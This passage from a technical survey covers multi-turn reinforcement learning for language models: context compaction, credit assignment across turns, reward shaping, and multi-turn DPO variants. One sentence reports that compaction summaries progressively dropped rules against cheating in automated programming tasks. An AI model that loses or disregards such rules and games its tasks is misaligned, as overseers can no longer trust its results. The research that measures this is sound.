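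Two details of that POMDP do not suit conversation. First, the model chooses its action from the current observation, which is enough only if the observation includes the history or a belief based on it. Second, Zhang and colleagues assume that only special actions such as tool calls can alter the state of the environment, and that ordinary text does not. This may be reasonable for an agent editing files, but when the environment is a user, ordinary text is the main thing that changes it.

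### When the model forgets and the user remembers

A language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once. When a conversation outgrows this context window, the software can drop the oldest messages (*truncation*) or replace them with a summary (*compaction*). Different transcripts can then lead to the same context, but the user still remembers what they wrote, so their response may depend on which transcript is the real one.

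Suppose a runner mentions early on that ibuprofen upsets their stomach, truncation removes the remark, and twenty turns later the model recommends ibuprofen. Of the users who made the remark, 80% reply "I already told you I can't take that", and nobody else does. If one in ten conversations that lead to this truncated context included the remark, the best estimate of the probability of that reply from the context alone is 0.08. With the removed turns also visible, the estimate would be 0.8 if the user had made the remark and zero otherwise. Earlier turns therefore improve the prediction even when the current context is known, which violates the Markov condition.

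The 0.08 also depends on the model's earlier behavior. If training makes the model ask about medicines at the start, the remark may appear in 30% of these conversations, and the same context and reply then lead to the complaint with probability 0.24. The transition probabilities between contexts change as the policy learns, so there is no fixed MDP over contexts. The full transcript is still a valid state, but the model no longer receives all of it.

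A summary can avoid this if it keeps what later reasoning depends on. Cao and Xie propose testing whether, given the summary, the model's later reasoning is almost independent of the history that the summary replaced. They trained a summarizer on this basis for mathematics and puzzles. A second, frozen model solves the problems and scores each summary by how well the solver's likely continuation can be predicted from the summary instead of the full history.

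In one demonstration, a small model (1.5 billion parameters) was given 64 multiplication problems in a single prompt. It got 46.9% right when it kept its whole history in context, and 82.2% right when a trained summary and the last few lines of working regularly replaced that history. Extra information should never hurt an ideal policy, because it could ignore it, but this model got worse as its context grew. A full transcript can therefore satisfy the Markov condition and still be a poor input for a particular model.

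Cao and Xie's test checks whether a summary preserves what the *model* would write next. In a conversation, the summary must also preserve what predicts the *user's* next message. In its plain form, the test strongly favoured copying the last tokens of the reasoning, so Cao and Xie gave more weight to the parts of the continuation that those tokens predicted badly. Even with that correction, a remark about ibuprofen that only matters twenty turns later would have little effect on the score.

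Summaries in real use do lose remarks of this kind. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 recorded coding sessions between people and AI agents. They used one language model to extract 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, and another to check whether the next summary kept them. The summaries dropped 19% of the constraints overall, or 24.5% according to a judge from a different model family. They dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what features to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the instructions about what to leave alone.

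The losses accumulate because each summary is written from the previous one. In automated programming tasks with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted 0.92 rules on average and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the summaries were supposed to include constraints. Test scores don't always reflect these losses. Two models with context windows of about a million tokens scored much the same however often compaction occurred, probably because they could reread their own files. Salle and colleagues did not measure whether the people in the recorded sessions got worse results. A user who notices the loss can repeat the instruction, but this takes an extra turn and may annoy the user.

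### Training the model to write its own summaries

If a later decision depends on a summary, writing the summary is itself an action, and reinforcement learning can train it. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, use one model both to carry out a task and to summarize its progress:

1. When fewer than 10,240 tokens of space remain, the software asks the model for a summary.
2. The software clears the context and restarts it with the system's instructions, the summary and usually the last two exchanges with the environment.
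3. The model carries on working. It can do this up to three times per task.
4. At the end, one reward for success or failure trains everything the model wrote, including the summaries.

Li and colleagues don't score the quality of summaries separately, because they think a hand-designed measure might miss details that matter later. They train with PPO. Each compaction splits the task into segments, and training each segment separately would put the final reward at the end of every one, as if an early summary came just before the outcome. They correct for this by shrinking the advantage estimates in earlier segments according to how many tokens the model wrote afterwards.

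The results below are for GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 200 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Compaction was allowed during the test for every row.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified subset | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 62.5% | 23.6% |
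| CompactionRL, but no training on the summary tokens | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| CompactionRL | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Training the summary tokens accounts for the difference between the last two rows. On the software-repair tasks, that difference is 1.9 points, but the scores without summary training had a standard deviation of 2.4 points over three evaluations, so this part of the gain is uncertain. Another test gives stronger evidence that summaries matter. Li and colleagues kept the working model fixed (the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash) and changed only the model that wrote the summaries, and success ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

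The smaller model also shows a form of covariate shift. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its software-repair score from 47.3% to 52.5% when neither training nor testing used compaction. When compaction was turned on only for testing, the trained model scored 48.2%. Part of its improvement on full histories did not carry over to summaries.

Li and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with a 160,000-token window and no compaction, and it scored 64.0% on software repair. CompactionRL scored 66.4% with an 80,000-token window, but three compactions let a model work through up to four windows of text, or 320,000 tokens. The comparison therefore does not show that a summary is better than the history it replaces.

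CompactionRL uses the final reward and estimated values to distinguish good summaries from bad ones. *Mosaic* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures each summary's contribution more directly. It divides an attempt into *sessions*, starting a new one whenever the context is rewritten. The common approach, known as broadcasting in the paper, gives every session in an attempt the same advantage. Mosaic adds a term for how much the session changed the probability that the model assigns to the known correct answer. For a compaction, this term compares the average log-probability of the answer's tokens given the summary with the average given the full context. This average falls if the summary drops a key fact and can rise if the summary removes clutter. Compactions raise the answer's probability less on average than sessions of searching and reading do, so Mosaic compares each session only with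 others of its type.

A second adjustment gives successful attempts more credit if they used fewer sessions. It also reduces the penalty for failed attempts that used more sessions, because giving up early may mean too little exploration.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and tested it on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult web-search questions. When trained with compaction, the model scored 35.31% with broadcasting and 38.86% with Mosaic, and the average number of sessions fell from 3.17 to 2.35. A model trained without compaction scored 34.68% when compaction was allowed at test time. On this benchmark, putting summaries into training added less than a percentage point by itself, and most of the gain came from Mosaic's two adjustments to the advantages.

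Both papers test tool use. No user replies to the model during a software repair or a web search, so neither paper shows how people react when the model has lost an instruction. Mosaic also needs a known correct answer, which most conversations lack. CompactionRL restarts the context with an instruction to continue "without asking any further questions", but in a conversation a question might be the best way to recover what the summary lost.

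### Deleting private reasoning between turns

Many models write private reasoning before each visible reply, and some software deletes that reasoning when the next turn begins. This differs from truncation because the user never saw the deleted text. Their next message depends on the visible conversation and their own knowledge, so $T$ is unchanged and the transcript still meets the Markov condition.

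What changes is the calculation of token probabilities. Let $z_h$ be the reasoning in turn $h$. In the first turn, the model reads $x_1$ and writes $z_1$ and then $y_1$. In the second, it reads $x_1$, $y_1$ and $x_2$, without $z_1$, and writes $z_2$ and $y_2$. No single string puts every token after the text that the model had in front of it at the time. The probability of what the model wrote has to be computed turn by turn:

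$$\pi(z_1,y_1\mid x_1)\;\pi(z_2,y_2\mid x_1,y_1,x_2).$$

Suppose a developer instead runs the finished transcript through the model once. If the first word of the reply had a probability of 0.9 with the plan in $z_1$ but has only 0.3 without it, PPO may compare the two and measure a two-thirds drop, even though the policy has not changed.

The correct calculation processes more text in total but needs a shorter context window. Suppose a conversation has ten turns, each with a 100-token message, 1,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token reply. If the software keeps all the reasoning, training needs one pass over 13,000 tokens. If it deletes the reasoning after each turn, training needs ten passes totaling 26,500 tokens, and the longest pass is 4,000 tokens.

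Deleting a model's reasoning loses no information about the user, since the model worked out its plan from the transcript and could in principle do so again. But redoing the reasoning uses more tokens and may produce a different plan. In a guessing game, for example, a model might pick an otter in its reasoning, answer three questions about it, and then, once that reasoning is deleted, answer the fourth as if it had picked a badger. Deleting search results or other tool output is worse, because the model cannot reconstruct them from the conversation.

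Salle and colleagues tested something close to this by removing earlier reasoning just before each summary. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did no worse. This is limited evidence, from three papers with two runs each, but it suggests some models rely on their old reasoning much more than others. It is unsettled how best to train around such gaps, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether to start a new session at each deletion or to join the pieces despite the missing text.

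### Memory from one conversation to the next

Some assistants keep notes about a user and add them to the start of later conversations. The opening state then depends partly on what the model did earlier, unlike a prompt taken from a stored file. If the assistant never asked the runner about swelling, the next conversation starts without that information.

The same thing happens without notes, because users remember earlier conversations too. The runner may come back and write "I rested and it still hurts", or may not come back. Suppose novices and experts are equally common among new users, but the model's answers are so technical that only 20% of novices return, compared with 60% of experts. Novices then make up 25% of returning users. If a returning user asks a basic question, the estimated probability that they are a novice rises to 0.67, compared with 0.86 for a new user who asks the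 same question. If clearer answers brought back 60% of both groups, both probabilities would be 0.86. The mix of returning users therefore depends on the policy, so the argument that $T$ stays fixed no longer applies to them.

A developer can restore the Markov condition by including all of a user's past conversations in the state and treating the whole series as one episode. That episode may last for months, and its states are even less likely to repeat. If each conversation is instead a separate episode, the Q-value of a reply leaves out its effect on whether the user returns and on the state in which the next conversation starts.

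## Assigning a conversation's reward to its turns

When a conversation gets one score at the end, that score has to be used to train the model on every reply. *Credit assignment* means working out how much each reply contributed to the score. This is harder across turns than within one reply, because part of the result depends on what the user happened to write. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO and PPO can still work despite this randomness, but it makes training noisier. In DPO the randomness does not average out, so extending it to conversations in the obvious way can favour the wrong reply even with unlimited data.

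### Why the user's words stay out of the loss

Let $\tau$ be a complete conversation of $H$ turns, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\rho$ the distribution of opening messages. The probability of the conversation is

$$P_\theta(\tau)=\rho(x_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi_\theta(y_h\mid s_h)\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}T(x_{h+1}\mid s_h,y_h).$$

The average score is the sum of $P_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$ over all possible conversations. Since $\nabla P_\theta = P_\theta\nabla\log P_\theta$, its gradient is

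$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_h\mid s_h)\Big].$$

The logarithm turns the products into sums, and the terms for $\rho$ and $T$ vanish from the gradient because neither depends on $\theta$. Within a single reply, the transition factors dropped out because they all equalled 1. Here they are usually far below 1, but they still drop out because changing the model's parameters does not change how a given user responds to a given reply.

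In practice, developers *mask* the user's tokens, which means the tokens stay in the context and affect the probabilities of later replies but add nothing to the loss. The model can still learn to influence the user. If asking about swelling leads runners to write something useful, conversations with that question score higher, and the gradient makes the question more likely even though no one calculates $T$.

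A language model also assigns probabilities to the user's words, so it is easy to include them by mistake. Each update would then contain an extra term that trains the model to write what users wrote in high-scoring conversations. That term is not part of $\nabla J$, and it changes the same parameters that produce the replies. (If the network in training also plays the user, $T$ does depend on $\theta$, so the derivation needs a frozen copy or a different model in the user's role.)

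Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, tested masking on models that solve math problems by writing code and reading its output, so a code interpreter takes the user's place in the transcript. They trained four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with a DPO-type loss, once with the interpreter's output masked and once with the whole transcript treated as the model's own text. Masking raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points for every model on both test sets. A person's messages are less predictable than an interpreter's output, so the effect in conversation may differ.

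### The same credit for every token

The gradient above weights every reply by the same $R(\tau)$. Averaged over everything that can happen after reply $y_h$, $R(\tau)$ equals $Q_h(s_h,y_h)$. Subtracting the state's value from this leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because reply probabilities sum to one, so raising some lowers others. The difference is the advantage, $A_h$, which is therefore the ideal credit for a reply, and uniform credit is a noisy estimate of it.

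The noise has an exact form. If the only reward comes at the end,

$$R(\tau)-V_1(s_1)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_h(s_h,y_h)+\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}L_h,\qquad L_h=V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\big[V_{h+1}\big].$$

The term $L_h$, the user's luck at turn $h$, is how much better or worse the conversation looks after the user's actual message than it was expected to look before the message arrived. For any given assistant reply, $L_h$ averages zero over the user's possible messages.

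To apply GRPO to conversations, a developer runs a group of conversations from the same opening message and gives every token in a conversation that conversation's score relative to the group. The group's average score estimates $V_1$, so each reply receives credit for all the advantages and all the luck in its conversation. If the ten advantages and nine luck terms of a ten-turn conversation have equal variance, only about 5% of the variance in a reply's credit comes from that reply.

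In the earlier example of an ambiguous request, asking first was worth 0.76 and answering at once was worth 0.67. If the model does each half the time, the opening state is worth 0.715 and the advantage of asking is 0.045. The table shows the credit that the clarifying question receives, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| After the question | Probability | Uniform credit | Change in value by the next turn | True advantage |
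|---|---|---|---|---|
| User replies, model answers correctly | 0.81 | +0.235 | +0.135 | +0.045 |
| User replies, model answers wrongly | 0.09 | −0.765 | +0.135 | +0.045 |
| User leaves | 0.10 | −0.765 | −0.765 | +0.045 |

All three kinds of credit average 0.045, so training on any of them will eventually favour asking the question. But with uniform credit, the model gets a large penalty for a good question whenever it answers badly afterwards. It would take about 180 conversations where the model asks first, and as many where it answers at once, for the difference between them to reach twice its standard error. In a single group of 64 conversations, split evenly between the two, answering at once would look better roughly one time in five.

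Giving every turn the same credit requires no model of the user and no value estimate, but it does require many conversations from the same opening, which a simulator can supply and a real person can't.

### Value estimates between turns

PPO reduces the noise with a learned estimate of $V$. After each token it computes how much the expected score has changed, and then adds up the present and later changes with shrinking weights:

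$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{i\ge 0}\lambda^i\,\delta_{t+i}.$$

This is *generalized advantage estimation* without discounting, with a trace weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=1$, the intermediate values cancel and the advantage is the final score minus $V(s_t)$. At $\lambda=0$, the next value estimate replaces the final score, which removes noise from later turns but makes the result depend entirely on that estimate's accuracy.

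In a conversation, the user's message separates the model's end marker from its next reply. The change in value across this gap should be measured from the state before the end marker to the state after the user's message. If the software also counts the user's tokens as steps, a 100-token message with $\lambda=0.95$ reduces the weight on everything after it to 0.6% of what it would otherwise be.

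Even without that mistake, weights that shrink with each token quickly become tiny. A change in value 300 tokens later gets a weight of $0.95^{300}$, or about 2 in 10 million. The outcome of a conversation therefore has almost no direct effect on how its first replies are trained. Their training depends instead on the value estimate rising or falling at the right places nearby.

One solution is to treat each reply as one step, so the change in value is $V(s_{h+1})-V(s_h)$. In the first reply's advantage, the next turn's change has a weight of 0.95, and the last turn's change in a ten-turn conversation still has a weight of 0.63. All tokens in a reply share its advantage, and the value network only has to be accurate at the start of each turn. The fourth column of the table shows this method with exact values and $\lambda=0$. A later wrong answer no longer counts against the question, but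 a user leaving still does. Removing the luck of the user's reaction would require sampling several reactions to the same question and averaging the results.

All this assumes that the value network has learned something useful. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) checked this for single replies to mathematics problems. They took about 5,000 partly finished solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, completed each one 20 times to estimate its true value, and compared PPO's estimates with these. Using the average score for the problem, as GRPO does, gave a mean error of 0.164. PPO's estimates had mostly collapsed to this average, and their error on new data was 0.161 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.169 at $\lambda=0.95$.

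A similar collapse in conversation would do more harm with per-token weights than with uniform credit. If the estimated value stays near the average until the last turn, it barely changes before then, so the early replies get almost no credit. Setting $\lambda=1$ avoids this but brings back the noise of uniform credit. The value of a conversation may be easier to learn than the value of a half-finished proof, since a message such as "That's not what I asked" is a strong clue that the conversation is going badly.

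The same paper estimates values without a separate network by pooling attempts that pass through similar states. Grouping partial solutions by the numbers they contain reduced the error from 0.164 to 0.136 in mathematics but didn't help with science questions, where numbers indicate progress poorly. A version for dialogue would need its own measure of similarity between transcripts.

### Extra rewards for individual turns

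Developers can also give rewards during the conversation, for example when the user supplies a missing fact. This brings the credit closer to the reply that earned it, but may change which policy earns the most reward. In the ambiguous-request example, when 30% of users leave after a question, asking is worth 0.58 and answering 0.67. A bonus of 0.1 for each question raises asking to 0.68, so the model learns to ask when it should answer.

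*Potential-based shaping* avoids this. The developer chooses a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and adds the change in that number to the reward:

$$r'_h=r_h+\Phi(s_{h+1})-\Phi(s_h).$$

Rafailov and colleagues note in *From r to Q\** that Ng and co-authors proved in 1999 that adding $\Phi(s_{h+1})-\Phi(s_h)$ to each turn's reward, where $\Phi$ is a function of the conversation's state, leaves the best policy unchanged. Over a whole conversation, the additions sum to $\Phi$ at the end minus $\Phi$ at the start. If $\Phi$ is zero at every ending, including those where the user leaves, this sum depends only on the opening message, which the model doesn't control. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the added term becomes $\gamma\Phi(s_{h+1})-\Phi(s_h)$.

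A developer could set $\Phi$ to 0.1 once the user has supplied the missing fact. The model then gains 0.1 when the fact arrives and loses 0.1 when the conversation ends. The loss at the end is easy to omit, but without it the bonus rewards the model for getting facts out of users whether or not those facts help.

Choosing $\Phi$ by hand is difficult, so researchers often estimate per-step rewards by running a model forward from each step and recording how often it succeeds. Xiong and colleagues point out that this success rate estimates a Q-value. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that using Q-values as rewards can produce a policy much worse than the best one. Using advantages as rewards gives the best policy, and the advantages can come from any policy, even a bad one.

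Suppose a direct answer succeeds 90% of the time and ends the conversation, while a needless question leads to an answer that succeeds 80% of the time. If each turn's reward is its Q-value, the direct answer gets 0.9, while the question and the answer after it get 0.8 each. Their total is 1.6 because the same chance of success is counted twice. If each turn's reward is its advantage, the question gets 0.8 minus the value of the opening state, and the later answer gets 0 because it is the only option there. The direct answer's total is then 0.1 higher, which matches the difference in success rates.

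This result follows from the performance difference lemma, because the advantages add up, on average, to the gain in score over the policy they were computed from. Using advantages as rewards is also a form of shaping, because an advantage is the reward plus the average change in value. Q-values still work for choosing between two replies to the same transcript.

### Extending DPO to conversations

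The derivation of DPO for conversations starts from the average score minus a KL penalty at every turn. The best policy for this objective satisfies

$$Q_h(s_h,y_h)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h\mid s_h)}+V_h(s_h),$$

where $Q$ and $V$ now include the penalties on later replies. At the last turn, $Q_H$ is the score of the conversation. Before that, $Q_h$ is the average of $V_{h+1}$ over the user's possible messages. Substituting one turn into the next gives

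$$R(\tau)=\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi^*(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h\mid s_h)}+V_1(s_1)+\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\Big(V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\big[V_{h+1}\big]\Big).$$

The last sum again consists of the luck terms $L_h$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two conversations' scores, so $V_1(s_1)$ cancels if both conversations begin with the same message.

When transitions are deterministic, the luck terms are also zero. There is only one possible next state, so $V_{h+1}$ equals its own average and the values telescope. Rafailov and colleagues use this to derive DPO token by token within a single reply. The only terms left are the log-ratios, which the developer can calculate from the two models.

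With a random user, the luck terms remain and usually differ between the two conversations. The values of the states that the user's messages led to do not cancel, even though the user's response probabilities cancel from the ratio between the trained and reference models' probabilities for a transcript.

Leaving out the luck terms can reverse the result. Suppose the model chooses between a general answer, after which the conversation always scores 0, and a clarifying question. If it asks the question, a quarter of users supply a key detail and the conversation scores 6. The rest reply vaguely and the conversation scores −1. For simplicity, training can change only the first reply. Asking the question scores 0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 on average, so it is the better choice.

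Raters comparing finished conversations prefer the one with the question to the one with the general answer with probability $\sigma(6)$, almost 1, when the user was helpful and $\sigma(-1)$, about 0.27, when the user was vague. Overall, they prefer it 45% of the time. Training with a DPO loss that masks the user's tokens but doesn't correct for luck in the user's reply fits this 45%, so the question gets a value about 0.2 lower than the answer. More data would only make the 45% estimate more precise.

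Uniform credit in GRPO contains the same luck but doesn't have this problem, because the luck enters the average directly and sums to zero. In DPO, the luck first passes through the logistic function, where a score of 6 has only slightly more effect than a score of 3. The masked loss therefore favours the reply that wins more comparisons over the one with the higher average score. Some developers might want that, but the derivation started from a different objective.

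Adding the luck terms back corrects the error. The helpful message was worth 6 − 0.75 = 5.25 more than expected, and the vague one was worth 1.75 less. With these terms in the loss, an advantage of 0.75 for the question predicts $\sigma(0.75+5.25)$ and $\sigma(0.75-1.75)$, which match the raters' preferences in both cases.

Luck can easily dominate in longer conversations. If each of nine user messages shifts the expected score with a standard deviation of 0.5, the combined shift in one conversation has a standard deviation of 1.5, and the difference between two independent conversations has a standard deviation of about 2.1. A difference of 2.1 turns a 50% preference into an 89% preference.

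### Two early answers: M-DPO and DMPO

Two papers from 2024 introduced the main ways of applying DPO across turns. Xiong and colleagues derived the equation with the luck terms, then chose a setting where those terms vanish. Their method, M-DPO, sums the log-ratios of the model's tokens over all turns and masks all other tokens. The masked loss is correct in their mathematics tasks because the code usually determines the interpreter's output.

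The researchers sampled 30 attempts at each problem, paired one that reached the right answer with one that didn't, and repeated the process for three rounds. Accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model rose from 77.5% to 83.9% on grade-school problems and from 46.1% to 51.2% on harder ones. Much of the gain came from updating the reference model after each round; with a fixed reference, accuracy reached only 79.9% and 48.0%.

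Xiong and colleagues state that this loss is biased for chats in which a person or another model writes the messages. They propose training a value network, estimating the luck terms by sampling, and adding them to the loss as a margin for each pair, but leave this to future work. The proposal removes much of DPO's simplicity because it requires a value estimate and samples of possible user replies. REFUEL fits differences in score directly, without the logistic function, so luck averages out.

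Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, changed the objective instead. Ordinary DPO penalizes the policy for choosing different replies from the reference model in a given state. Their method, DMPO, penalizes differences in how often the two models visit each combination of state and reply, with later turns discounted by a factor $\gamma$. If a policy could produce any set of frequencies it liked, the best one would be

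$$d^*(s,y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,d_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,y)\,e^{r(s,y)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z$ is the same for every state, so it cancels between two conversations once the loss adjusts for their lengths. The transition probabilities cancel too, because they are the same for both models. What remains resembles M-DPO, but with a weight on each turn's log-ratio:

$$\phi_h=\gamma^{h-1}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{H-h+1}}{1-\gamma^{H}}.$$

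For five turns and $\gamma=0.9$, the weights are 1.00, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. The first reply has the most weight because it affects how often every later state occurs.

DMPO's weak point is its assumption that a policy can produce any frequencies. Suppose half of users answer a question and half ignore it, and conversations with an answer score higher. Under the formula for $d^*$, users would answer in a larger share of conversations, but no policy can change that split after the same question. DMPO therefore doesn't solve the problem of luck, and its weights depend only on a turn's position, regardless of what the user wrote. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum may be unreachable when each state contains the previous one. They say that in general no loss can rigorously optimize the objective in changing multi-turn environments, and call DMPO a good approximation.

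The DMPO paper also argues that ordinary DPO fails across turns because its normalizing terms depend on the state and cannot cancel. Derivations by Xiong and colleagues and by Rafailov and colleagues show that this is true only when transitions are random. When transitions are deterministic, the terms telescope and plain DPO with masking has the right optimum, so the case for DMPO in that setting must rest on its experimental results.

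The results are mixed. Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on online shopping, science experiments and household tasks, all in text simulators without a human user. When the losing examples included repetitive or meaningless actions, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons. The average improvement over all ten was only about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, because one model did noticeably worse on familiar household tasks. With cleaner examples, DMPO scored 0.724 against 0.685 for a DPO-based method on familiar science tasks, but the differences on shopping and unfamiliar science tasks were under 0.01. A smaller $\gamma$ worked better with noisy examples, probably because the bad actions tended to come late.

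Developers of tool-using agents still use DMPO. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applies it to agents that work in the command line, on the grounds that standard DPO treats the whole sequence as one step and ignores changes in the environment. That argument is weaker if the commands largely determine the output. It applies much better to a conversation with a person, but DMPO's own assumption also fails there.

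### Does one score per conversation need more data?

Rating every turn takes more work than rating a conversation once, so developers need to know whether it reduces the number of conversations they must collect. Jia and colleagues analyse this for a fixed dataset. They assume that the total score is the sum of the rewards for each step, and fit a reward model whose step rewards add up to the recorded totals.

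Errors could hide in such a fit. The model might overrate turn two by 0.3 and underrate turn five by 0.3, leaving the total correct. Jia and colleagues show that this is limited when many different paths pass through the same state. Different beginnings then combine with different endings, and the errors would have to cancel in every combination. With $n$ recorded sequences of $H$ steps, the error in a new policy's predicted score is at most proportional to

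$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{C/n},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. Here $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some state and how often the recorded policy did. Methods that see a reward for every step also need more data as $C$ grows. A single score is therefore no harder to learn from, up to a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps.

This is less reassuring for conversations, where the state is the transcript. Together, the state and reply at turn ten contain all ten replies. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each of them, the ratio is $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Jia and colleagues note that when the state contains the whole history, $C$ essentially becomes the ratio for complete sequences, which can grow exponentially with length. The two kinds of feedback remain comparable in this analysis, but learning from either may require an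 enormous dataset. The argument about hidden errors is also weaker, because transcripts that diverge never return to the same state. A compact state, such as a belief about the user, would help with both problems if it kept everything relevant.

The comparison changes when the model collects its own conversations during training. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that can learn efficiently from final scores alone, provided that some single data distribution covers reasonably well all the policies it might try. To help determine which steps contributed to the score, the algorithm runs the new policy for the first $h$ steps and a reference policy for the rest, for each possible $h$.

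They also construct a two-step problem with known transitions in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters, $d$. With a reward after each step, it grows only in proportion to $d^2$. Per-turn feedback can therefore make a large difference even in a short conversation, although this example is a worst case and ordinary dialogue may be much easier.

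Their analysis also identifies a risk for RLHF. If the algorithm first fits a reward model to the final scores and then uses it to choose what to explore, errors in the reward model can confine it to conversations that don't help correct those errors, however many it collects. Their own algorithm avoids this by fitting the rewards and values together. Standard RLHF also fits its reward model first, but its KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the data that model was trained on.

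## What published training recipes do with multi-turn conversations

How a training recipe treats a conversation depends on where the earlier turns come from, which replies the training optimizes, what determines the reward, and whether anyone answers the model during training. The best-known chat recipes of 2022 to 2024 used multi-turn conversations, but nobody answered the replies the model wrote during optimization. From 2025, some developers added a simulated user, mostly for customer-service tasks whose outcome a program can check.

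### Stored conversations as prompts

In OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe, an episode was one prompt and one scored reply. The prompts came from customers trying an earlier version of the model, so any earlier turns came from that version or from the customers themselves. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI removed duplicates by looking for prompts that shared a long opening. This step probably tended to keep only one prompt from each conversation, because each successive prompt repeats the whole transcript so far.

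For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected dialogues by having crowdworkers chat with the company's models. At each turn a worker saw two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model wrote a single reply to each prompt from these comparisons, and a preference model scored it. Workers had answered the older models' replies during data collection, but no one answered the replies written in this stage.

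The way workers chose replies also shaped the conversation histories. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two replies, so those transcripts contain replies that a well-trained model should rarely give. A model may learn from them how to recover from a bad start, but they are a poor sample of the conversations it will have.

The DPO paper reused about 170,000 of these transcripts, each ending in a preferred and a rejected reply. The researchers had no access to the models that wrote the replies, so they fine-tuned an open model on the preferred ones and used it as the reference model. They trained on dialogues of any length but tested only on single-turn dialogues, so their result provides little evidence about how the method affects longer conversations.

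Meta's recipes used more recent conversation histories. For *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues collected over a million comparisons, from dialogues that averaged 3.9 turns. They gathered new comparisons with recent versions of the model so that the reward model would stay accurate on the newest version's output. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes six rounds of fine-tuning and DPO that relied mainly on the latest batches of comparisons for the same reason, which reduces covariate shift between rounds. Each comparison still concerns one reply, though, and the user's next message is only context for later replies, not evidence about the earlier one.

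Llama 2 also needed a separate fix because it stopped following instructions after a few turns, such as an opening request to answer only in emojis. Touvron and colleagues attached the instruction to every user message, sampled replies, and then deleted the instruction from all messages except the first. They fine-tuned the model on the resulting dialogues, with the loss set to zero on every turn before the last. The model thus learned to keep following an instruction that its earlier replies had followed, but it got no practice at returning to one it had already dropped.

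| Recipe | Earlier turns | Replies optimized | What the reward depends on | Does a user answer during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Customers' prompts, few of them chat | The final reply | The prompt and that reply | No |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworkers' dialogues with Anthropic's models | The final reply | The transcript up to and including that reply | No |
| DPO on Anthropic's data | The same dialogues | The final reply | A recorded choice between two final replies | No |
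| Llama 2 | Annotators' dialogues with recent versions | The final reply | The transcript up to and including that reply | No |
| Llama 3 | Annotators' dialogues with recent versions | The final reply | A recorded choice between two final replies | No |

### Three meanings of "multi-turn RL"

Newer papers often advertise multi-turn reinforcement learning, but the phrase covers three different situations:

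- A user makes one request, and the model calls tools several times before answering. The "turns" are exchanges with a search engine, a database or a code interpreter. CompactionRL and Mosaic train this way.
- The model attempts a problem, a program reports what went wrong, and the model tries again. Each message from the program looks like a user's turn, but it follows a fixed rule. The coding method COBALT belongs here.
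- A language model plays a person with a goal, who answers questions, objects, changes their mind or leaves.

The model's wording affects what a *user* does next only in simulated conversation, and the labels in training software don't always show whether a setup simulates one. nano-verl's *Interaction System for Multi-turn RL Training* describes a loop that alternates between "generating" and "interacting", with separate limits on user turns and assistant turns. Its example uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and the "user" is a program that checks the answer and tells the model to try again if it is wrong.

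Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *MUA-RL*. They call training with tool calls "multi-step" and reserve "multi-turn user-interacting" for training in which the model also exchanges messages with a user.

### What the large developers report

Technical reports from 2025 describe all these situations, usually in a few sentences each. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that during agent training, the model went through complete cycles of interaction with feedback from real environments. This description clearly covers tool use, but it doesn't establish whether a simulated person took part.

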